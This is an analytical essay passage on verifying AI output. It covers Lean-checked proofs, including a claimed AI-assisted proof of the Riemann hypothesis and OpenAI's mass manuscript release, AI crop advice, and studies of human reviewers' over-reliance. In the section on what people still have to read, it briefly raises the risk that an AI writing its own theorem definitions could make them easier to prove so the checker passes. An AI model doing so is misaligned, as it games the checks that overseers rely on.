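Mathematicians don't need experiments to establish a theorem, and a computer can check every step of a proof if it is written in a formal language rather than ordinary mathematical prose. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues gave Denario an unsolved problem in pure mathematics and got five papers with titles, abstracts and phrases such as "main theorem", but no real proofs, and it took a detailed reading to establish that the papers had no substance.

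*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often write such proofs in a language called Lean, where a program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the step, or how they thought of it. The kernel rejects the kind of fluent but wrong argument that can mislead a doctor.

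In November 2026, this method passed its largest public test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page note but no paper, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.)

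Volunteers ran the Riemann proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages, so the communities did not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or any single program. The volunteers used several because a kernel can have a bug that lets a false proof through, and developers found one in Lean's official kernel earlier in 2026. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

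A very large file could also hide an extra axiom (an assumption that Lean accepts without proof) or code that interferes with the checking. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. To rule out interference, the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained no code to run.

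The checking required surprisingly few resources. Sutherland's instructions for repeating it call for about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. On large multi-processor machines, one independent checker took just under 28 minutes and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Writing the formal proof used to take the most work, but AI can now do much of it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

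### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. It would be natural to state this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false.

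Lean accepts this false claim as a well-formed statement, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier than the real theorem is more dangerous, because an AI may find a valid proof of the easier statement, and every checker will accept that proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was easy to check. It takes up two lines in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. In ordinary notation, it says that

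if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. A reader has to know why the exceptions are harmless. The negative even numbers are well-known zeros that the hypothesis has never covered. At s = 1 the function has no value in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to give it one, so the statement leaves that point out. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. A number theorist could therefore judge what the 17 million lines establish by reading two of them and the definitions they depend on.

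Other theorems need far more reading. In a post on Xena, Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. An AI-generated proof by the company Axiom covers the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

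Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for accidental errors, since a random mistake in a definition would probably make such a precise theorem false. It is less reassuring if the AI that wrote the definitions also had to find the proof, because a slightly wrong definition could have made the theorem easier to prove. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI but worry that calls to formalise everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage. Definitions that nobody has read could cause such damage, because later proofs build on them.

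### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Dozens of people rushed to check the Riemann proof, a single result. A month and a half earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts at once, all produced by an unreleased AI model, claiming progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

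About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew had none, and the problem was a sign error (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse), which a kernel would typically catch. This is weak evidence that manuscripts with code are safer. If errors were unrelated to whether a manuscript had code, there would still be about a 17% chance that all three withdrawn ones lacked it, and if the three shared the same sign error, they amount to only one case. The other 719 of the 722 manuscripts may also contain errors, since a day is not long enough for anyone to have read them properly.

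A paper can come with Lean code that does not check its main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code does not even state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the words "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

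By mid-November, nobody had systematically run all the necessary tests on many of these manuscripts, though Buzzard had no reason to think they would fail. They differed from the Riemann proof mostly in how much attention they received, because a famous result attracts volunteers with large computers, while a minor result among 722 may wait a long time for somebody to compare its statement with its code.

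### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Mathematicians learned from certification that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof. Since Alpöge released no paper, other mathematicians had to look for those ideas in the code. This is worth doing because a new idea can often solve other problems, and someone who understands it can tell which ones. A kernel can't measure whether anyone has understood a proof. That would take something like a comprehension test.

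An engineer can safely use a certified theorem without understanding its proof. But most questions in medicine and biology can't be settled by proof alone. Even if someone wrote a mathematical model of how cooling affects the brain and formally proved what follows from it, a biologist would still have to check whether the model is accurate for mice.

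## Checking AI advice on crops

Crops grow outdoors in soil that varies from field to field, and a farmer may not know until harvest whether advice was good. Some bad advice is much easier to catch. In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, in eastern China, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. He sprayed what it recommended and lost about 25 acres of seedlings, according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*. One of the two herbicides was fomesafen, which kills broad-leaved weeds in soybean fields, and sesame is also a broad-leaved plant. 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) reports that a local pesticide dealer said fomesafen can't be used on sesame. Pesticide labels list the crops a product is for, so reading the label would probably have saved the seedlings.

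The farmer doubted the app at first, but after a year of mostly good answers he followed it completely. No agronomist saw the sesame plan before he sprayed, so the case provides little evidence about expert review. An agronomist would also have had to check things that are harder to verify than the label.

### What a label can settle

| Claim in the advice | What settles it | How long that takes |
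|---|---|---|
| The product is registered for this crop in this country | The label or the national pesticide register | Minutes |
| The dose is within the limit | The label | Minutes |
| People can return to the field after a certain time (the re-entry interval) | The label | Minutes |
| The crop is at the right growth stage for the product | The label and a look at the crop | A visit or a good recent photo |
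| The damage comes from the pest that the AI named | A close look at the plants, sometimes a laboratory test | Hours to days |
| There are enough pests to make spraying worthwhile | A count in several parts of the field | A visit |
| The treatment will raise the yield | A trial with untreated plots | A season or more |

Software can do much of the checking in the first few rows. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisory system for Ghana that turns a farmer's pest report into a search of a pesticide database and drafts advice from the results. A second AI component then checks that each product is registered, that the dose suits the crop's growth stage and that no regional ban applies. The researchers tested the system on 1,240 simulated reports, with another AI model as the judge. The full system followed every rule in 94% of its answers, compared with 62% for a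 small OpenAI model working alone.

These checks work only if the database is local and up to date. Even then, they show only that a spray is allowed. A farmer could still apply a registered product at the right dose to a crop that has a different disease, or too few insects to justify spraying.

### What takes a visit or a season

A simple question can have opposite answers in two places. The Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation* describes an experiment in which researchers asked three OpenAI models whether five acres of pasture per cow and calf is enough. They asked each model 1,000 times for a dry county in Texas and a wetter one in Florida. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, depending on the model. Accuracies so close to 0% and 100% suggest that a model usually gave the same answer every time, although the Extension Foundation, which makes a competing chatbot, sums up the result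 as 1,000 different answers. A repeated error is harder for a reviewer to catch than a varying one, because asking again would not reveal it. The models are old, and a newer one may answer more accurately for both counties, but the reviewer still has to know which county the answer is for.

Crop experts notice when advice ignores local conditions. In *A human in the loop approach to applying large language models*, Mourtzinis, Silva and colleagues (2025) had five AI systems each write a soybean management plan for the whole United States and asked 44 soybean experts to rate the plans. Google's Gemini wrote the best-rated plan, which about 88% of the experts rated good or excellent for correctness and 74% for practicality. The researchers' own system, which drew on published field studies, did well on correctness (77%), but nearly 19% of experts rated its practicality as poor. Mourtzinis and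 colleagues suggest that studies from research stations may not reflect conditions on commercial farms. They also note that the best planting date in one region can be wrong in another, so an expert could agree with every general statement in a plan and still not recommend it to a nearby farmer.

The last row of the table is the hardest to check. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o made decisions for a plot in a Nebraska farming competition, including planting, irrigation and pest control. The plot's yield ranked in the top third and was significantly higher than the average for farmer-managed plots. But ChatGPT used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and the researchers sometimes adjusted its recommendations. The yield therefore reflects a season of decisions by both ChatGPT and the researchers, so it can't show whether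 any one piece of advice was right.

Testing one piece of advice takes many plots, because yields vary even when farmers treat every plot alike. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)²

plots, where s is the ordinary spread in yields (the standard deviation) and δ is the difference that the advice makes. If s is 10% of the average yield and the advice adds 5%, a trial needs about 63 plots with the treatment and 63 without. It would still cover only one season's weather. Asking a second AI is no substitute. Wyckhuys (2025) compared what DeepSeek and the free version of ChatGPT reported about controlling nine pests, weeds and plant diseases, and DeepSeek's estimates of how well treatments work were 21.6% higher.

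By the same formula, a large enough effect can be detected with very few plots. The sesame seedlings were failing the day after the farmer sprayed them. If he had sprayed one strip first and waited a few days, he would have lost only the strip. Doctors can rarely run such a test on patients, but a farmer can leave part of a field untreated at little cost. A test strip usually reveals serious crop damage but often misses a small benefit. It also can't show whether a product is illegal or whether its residues will make the harvest unsafe to eat.

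### What 135 reviewed reports show

In the Ghanaian system, drafts go to extension officers, the public advisers to farmers, who can approve or edit them. Li and colleagues analysed 135 reports from training workshops. Officers left 102 drafts unchanged, edited 14 without altering the advice, and made substantive changes to 19. Sixteen of the substantive changes concerned the choice or dose of pesticide, nine concerned safety, and nine concerned field inspection or non-chemical control, with some drafts counted more than once.

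Li and colleagues treat the 116 drafts that officers accepted as correct, which gives an accuracy of 85.9%. They consider the officers' decisions a reliable standard because the officers were certified professionals. This assumes that the officers missed no errors, but the professionals in the medical experiments missed many. Suppose all 19 changes corrected real errors. If the officers caught 80% of the errors, there were about 24 in total, and 82% of the drafts were right. If they caught half, there were 38 errors, and 72% of the drafts were right.

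The true figure could also be higher than 85.9%. In some of the 19 drafts, officers added a local brand name or worked out how many millilitres of product to put in a knapsack sprayer. These edits can be very useful to a farmer even when the draft had no mistakes.

None of the three kinds of edit changed a diagnosis. This is weak evidence that the diagnoses were all correct, because a wrong diagnosis is harder to catch from a report than a wrong dose. The AI may still have named the right pest every time, and 25 of the 30 officers who answered a survey agreed that it was good at identifying pests from their photos.

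In the same survey, 14 of the 30 officers (46.7%) agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes or giving incorrect advice. Li and colleagues describe this as officers noticing mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but 46.7% is the share of officers who agreed, not the share of cases with mistakes. An officer who had seen one bad answer among dozens could have agreed.

A missed error could also reach more than one farmer. The system stores advice that an officer has approved and reuses it when a new report has the same crop, pest and growth stage and is otherwise similar enough. In the simulation, it answered 59.6% of reports this way. Reuse saves time and spreads good corrections, but it also spreads any errors the officer approved. Officers should probably check advice more carefully when it will be stored for reuse than when it is for a single farmer.

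### The AI judge's score

Li and colleagues also used the 135 reports to test the AI judge that scored their simulation. The judge had to predict which drafts the officers had changed. The results they report imply these counts:

| | Officers changed the draft | Officers accepted the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flagged it | 16 | 2 |
| The judge passed it | 3 | 114 |

The judge therefore agreed with the officers on 130 of 135 drafts, or 96.3%, whereas Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.9%. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Given how often each side flagged or changed a draft, chance alone would produce agreement on

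(18 × 19 + 117 × 116) / 135² = 76.3%

of drafts, so kappa is (0.963 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.763), or about 0.84. The other scores that Li and colleagues report do fit the counts, so the mistake is probably in the accuracy and kappa. It makes the judge look worse than it was.

Even the corrected accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every draft would have scored 85.9%. The judge found 16 of the 19 changed drafts, which is more informative, but with so few of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 94%.

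All these figures measure agreement with the officers. If both an officer and the judge approved an unregistered product, that counts as a success in the table. The two drafts that only the judge flagged count as false alarms, but they might be errors that the officers overlooked. Checking the drafts against the pesticide register could settle this, at least if the judge objected to a product or dose.

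### Checking the reviewers' consistency

The non-profit Digital Green has a more elaborate procedure for checking Farmer.Chat, its chatbot for farmers, which has answered over 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how four agricultural experts with five to ten years of experience review its answers. They score each one from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, then write a corrected version for training the AI.

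The team starts with questions that are common, unfamiliar or ambiguous, that the model answers with low confidence, or that reviewers have flagged before. Starting with common questions is efficient because about 20% of question types account for 70% of the volume. Answers that recommend a banned pesticide or leave out required safety instructions are excluded, even if the rest of the answer is good.

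Two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers. If their scores differ by more than a point on any of the five measures, a senior agronomist decides. Answers that the team has scored before make up 10% of the review queue, and rescoring them can reveal whether a reviewer has become stricter or more lenient. Every 100 new answers therefore require about 133 reviews, including 20 second reviews and about 13 reviews of previously scored answers.

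The reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses and application rates. They agreed less on practices, such as timing or the choice between organic and chemical methods. Singh and colleagues attribute this to legitimate differences between regions and methods, and they keep both answers when both are reasonable. That is sensible, but some of the disagreement may also come from reviewers who don't know the answer. Agreement on a dose doesn't prove it is right either, since two reviewers in the same district may have learned the same outdated figure.

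If a reviewer scores last year's answer differently this year, their standards may have drifted, or they may know that the government has since banned the product. Recording the date and the source of each dose with the answer would help distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues already keep an audit trail of every scoring decision.

This procedure improves the answers before farmers ask for them, so four experts can influence advice to far more people than they could visit, though they still can't see the farmers' fields. Rice pests and approved pesticides differ between Bihar, the Indian state where the reviewers are based, and western Kenya, and Singh and colleagues accept that such advice needs experts from each region.

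### Whether advisers have time to check

The Ghanaian officers supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, although a few officers with very large numbers probably raise that average. If every farmer sent one report a season and a label check took five minutes, an officer would need about 123 hours, or three working weeks, to check them all. Visiting each farmer's field for half a day would take about three years.

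*Generative AI use and advisory performance among agricultural extension agents in Benin* (Gouroubera, Segnon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 240 advisers between March and May 2024. Advisers who reported heavier workloads and more time pressure tended to use AI more. The paper suggests that the same pressures could leave them less time to check its output. This is plausible, and would mean the advisers who use AI most check it least, but the survey did not measure checking.

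Even the link with AI use was weak. Workload and time pressure each had a correlation of about 0.17 with use, so either one alone accounts for about 3% of the differences in use between advisers. In the researchers' full model, the evidence for workload is borderline. They report a p-value of 0.044, but their test statistic of 1.92 corresponds to about 0.055, slightly above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it also can't show whether workload and time pressure came before AI use or after it.

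Advisers who used AI more got better ratings from their supervisors, who rated them on the number of farmers trained and the speed, precision and relevance of their advice. An adviser could earn a better rating by working faster, so the better ratings aren't evidence that the advice was more often right.

Crop advisers in North America seem to want to check AI advice without doing much extra work. The University of Vermont reports that Maaz Gardezi and colleagues had more than 2,000 of them evaluate imaginary AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, precision, data requirements and who owned the data. Advisers preferred tools that let them edit recommendations, adjust for local conditions and verify advice in the field. They also preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input over more accurate ones that needed extensive data from the farm.

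These preferences partly conflict, because an adviser may need the measurements that a tool doesn't require in order to verify its advice. But the advisers were choosing between descriptions of tools, and might choose differently after a bad recommendation had cost a client money. Developers should ask only for a few measurements that could change the advice, such as the growth stage or a pest count.

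### Tests against extension guidance

Advisers can check an AI's answers less if it rarely makes mistakes. University extension services, which turn research into advice for farmers, have therefore begun testing chatbots against their own guidance. Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes a test of eight models on ten questions about growing cucumbers. *AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026) reports that free Gemini and Grok 3 gave relatively strong answers, while other answers were incomplete or too general, and some could mislead growers in particular regions. According to Vegetable Growers News (2026), paid tools generally did better than free ones, though free Gemini was a surprising exception. Ten questions about one crop are too few to rank the models reliably, and newer models have since replaced several of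 those tested.

In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four weed scientists put farmers' questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and ExtensionBot, which draws on extension material. The four chatbots performed fairly similarly overall. ExtensionBot's maker, the Extension Foundation, says it was the only one that consistently linked to its sources. Such links can make answers faster to check, even if the answers are no better, because the reviewer doesn't have to search for the relevant guidance. The scientists looked into an unsourced claim by DeepSeek about weeds that resist several herbicides and found that it was wrong.

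A larger test, AI AgriBench, compares chatbots' answers with 416 reference answers based on extension documents. More than 20 agronomists helped select and edit the reference answers, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*. The experts reviewed 951 question-and-answer pairs and kept fewer than half, according to AI AgriBench. Three AI judges then score the chatbots. The organisers say that the best models have a deep understanding of agronomy, but that real farmers' questions require further abilities, which they plan to test later.

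One of those abilities is recognising that a question can't be answered yet. A farmer who asks what to spray on yellowing maize may not have mentioned the growth stage or the recent rain. CropWizard's *Benchmarking Research and AI AgriBench* describes MIRAGE, a benchmark that uses photos and conversations between the public and agricultural experts. It tests whether a model asks for clarification when it needs to. *Beyond the model*, from the agricultural policy institute IFPRI, reports a proposal to evaluate whole advisory systems in the field as well as the models inside them.

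### Wrong advice on purpose

No published experiment appears to have given agronomists deliberately wrong AI advice and counted how many errors they caught. The soybean experts rated plans that may have contained mistakes, but nobody had inserted any on purpose, so their ratings don't give a detection rate. The Ghanaian reports have the same limitation, so nobody knows whether agronomists would do better than the doctors and radiologists who missed so many errors.

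Officers might catch wrong doses more often than doctors catch wrong diagnoses, because they can check a dose against the product label and doctors often have no such definite reference. They might do no better when a draft names a plausible but wrong pest. An experiment should test both kinds of error, for example with 20 drafts that recommend an unregistered product or an excessive dose and 20 that name the wrong pest for the photo, mixed into a larger number of correct drafts. Researchers would first need to establish the right diagnoses by examining the plants or sending samples to a laboratory. If an officer caught half of the 20 errors of one kind, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, so the study would need several officers.

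Such an experiment would be safer than many in medicine, because the officers could review old reports and no farmer would have to spray anything. Researchers could also give the pesticide register to only half of the officers. If those officers caught many more of the dosing errors, the others probably missed them because they lacked information rather than because they were careless.

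## Choosing what the expert sees, and when

An organisation can choose what an expert sees when reviewing an AI's answer. It can show the answer alone, or add the AI's explanation, a confidence score, the evidence the AI found, a reference source such as a pesticide register, or arguments for two opposite answers. It can also withhold the AI's answer until the expert has written down a judgment. Some of these options help reviewers catch errors, but some very common ones make them worse at it.

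The most detailed comparison comes from Google DeepMind, where Jain and colleagues had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's chatbot. The participants were not domain experts. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Medical researchers have tested doctors but compared fewer options.

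### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from the chatbot's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence score was the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

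The AI's verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right for 80.6%. Replacing the AI with people would therefore have lowered accuracy overall. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right for 60.5% and the human majority was right for 71.3%.

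An organisation could send those 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the other 1,638. If s is the share of sentences that people get, h is their accuracy on those sentences and a is the AI's accuracy on the same ones, this routing raises overall accuracy by

s × (h − a) = (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

That raises the total from 87.7% to 89.3%, which removes about 30 of the 236 errors. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the result probably overstates the gain slightly.

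Routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is less accurate, and it doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. By these figures, the 1,638 sentences that no person saw contained about 125 errors. Even if reviewers had corrected every error in the other 280, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. An organisation that routes work this way should still have people check a random sample of the confident answers.

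### What to show beside a doubtful sentence

In the next experiment, ten separate groups of about 72 people rated the doubtful sentences. One group had no help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table gives some of the results for the 280 sentences. The figures are averages for individual raters, so the figure for the group without help is lower than the majority vote's 71.3%.

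| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

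The 45%, which follows from the other two figures in its row, means that people who saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning did worse than a coin toss. The same display helped them most when the AI was right, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing the quotes without a verdict improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. This is probably because the AI sometimes found a relevant quote but misjudged it, and a rater who saw only the quote could still judge it correctly.

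The evidence against showing verdicts with reasoning is stronger than the evidence for showing quotes. The harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning was very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of quotes had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none had any effect, there was up to about a 19% chance that at least one comparison would produce a p-value this low.

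A verdict alone did not clearly cause over-reliance, but a verdict with a confidence score did. The score could hardly help raters decide which sentences to doubt, because all 280 had scores of 62% or lower. By contrast, the reliability ratings that helped doctors in the follow-up to Qazi and colleagues' trial varied from one recommendation to the next. If an organisation has already used the AI's confidence to choose what people review, also showing them the score may add little.

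People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still over-relied on them when paid for accuracy. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people working without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. A larger reward had reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. But anyone who looked closely at a wrong explanation there could see the path cross a wall, whereas careful reading may not reveal the error in a plausible paragraph.

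Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found a similar result with a different task. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, they asked people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an AI explanation of why the answer was right. The paragraphs and the explanation both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanation missed more errors. For complicated answers, the full article may still be the better choice.

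Explanations don't always do harm, however. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that people using an AI fact-checker gave most weight to the evidence, whether or not they also saw an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, adds that the explanations did not increase over-reliance and that people often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations. Jain and colleagues' raters also had evidence beside the reasoning, but the evidence didn't protect them, perhaps because they were judging sentences that were difficult for the AI, where the evidence was less likely to be conclusive.

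### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotes, and again took a majority vote. The majority was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy across all 1,918 to 91.3%. People and AI together now clearly beat the AI alone. This is called complementarity, and it is rare when the AI is more accurate than the people.

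Checking the 280 sentences took roughly 100 hours, at about five ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour. This left about 69 fewer errors than using the AI alone, so removing each error took around an hour and a half. All nine kinds of help made raters slower than they were with no help.

The quotes may not have caused all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so some raters had already practised. A third round of experiments suggests that practice matters a good deal. By then, individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Using their majority votes on the doubtful sentences gave a routed total of 90.3%. With the quotes, the total was 90.5%, no real improvement.

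Seeing the AI's full output now lowered these practised raters' scores on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% without help to 70.0% with the quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. This is probably because they had become more skilled and so had more to lose by deferring to the AI. Routing still helped, because the raters beat the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. An organisation that tests a display on new staff should therefore test it again a few months later, when they have had practice. The result also gives some reason to doubt that help designed for laypeople will suit experts.

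### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions that most people can't answer without specialist knowledge. The participants were not domain experts either. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or Lojban (an invented language).

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, first on their own and again after discussing the question with an AI assistant. Half also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the discussion. The researchers told everyone that the assistant was right most of the time but not always. They chose the questions so that the assistant's answers in an earlier test were right on exactly three of the four.

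Before the discussion, people were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by copying the assistant. They reached the right answer despite the assistant's wrong one in 72 of 192 cases, and these figures imply that they rejected its right answer in about 100 of 576. Luck also contributed to their successes. In 20 of the 72 cases, the assistant supported the right answer in the conversation after giving the wrong one in the earlier test. In 40 others, people either noticed the assistant's contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several of its replies, and a more consistent AI would give them fewer such clues.

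People who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't, but the planned test found no clear benefit. They moved less towards the assistant's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. This second result is promising, but it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Jain and colleagues' raters also avoided over-reliance when they saw opposing write-ups, but they may have ignored the write-ups, since they had twice as much text to read as any other group.

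### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

The second experiment gave people far more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Before researching a question, they saw GPT-4's answer and its argument for it. The answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, also written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

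The list did not help. People who had it scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Specialists who reviewed the suggested questions thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people researched the questions without AI and also scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, though two others did very badly.

People also became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, like the trial results in the AI's answer about brain bleeds. Confirming each one makes the conclusion feel safer, even though none of them shows that the conclusion follows.

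The experiment can't fully separate this bias from the difficulty of the questions. Someone who had never seen the AI's answer might have read the same websites and come to believe the same wrong thing. To find out, researchers would need to compare how confident people become in the same wrong answers with and without the AI's argument. Confidence in wrong answers rose even in a later group that earned 15 dollars for each correct answer.

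These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants beat both the AI and their own unaided scores. After reanalysing the data, Recchia and colleagues suggest that those participants contributed facts the model lacked. Their evidence is the length of the participants' conversations with the model. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 and 5.8). Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for questions about a long text, so their reanalysis doesn't explain all of the participants' gains.

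Routing by confidence exploits gaps in the AI's knowledge more systematically, by using people where the AI is weak. It too will help less as AI improves, unless people can still learn something about the doubtful cases that the AI can't. Domain experts are more likely to do this than the participants in these studies. Of the 116 people in the second experiment, including ten who worked without AI, only 16 reported professional experience or training in medicine, and only ten in law.

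### Explanations for doctors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 101 American radiologists. They gave the radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in one of three formats.

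| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy in this format | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

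The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain is clearly different from zero. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors.

The last column only partly supports that conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a list of five, but about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. With 20 cases in total, that extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between those two groups. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for the AI's accuracy, but it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three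 formats were right or all three were wrong.

The list did poorly, although it should have suited doctors, who routinely list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. But the AI also made mistakes on different cases in different formats, and the mistakes in the list may have been harder to spot.

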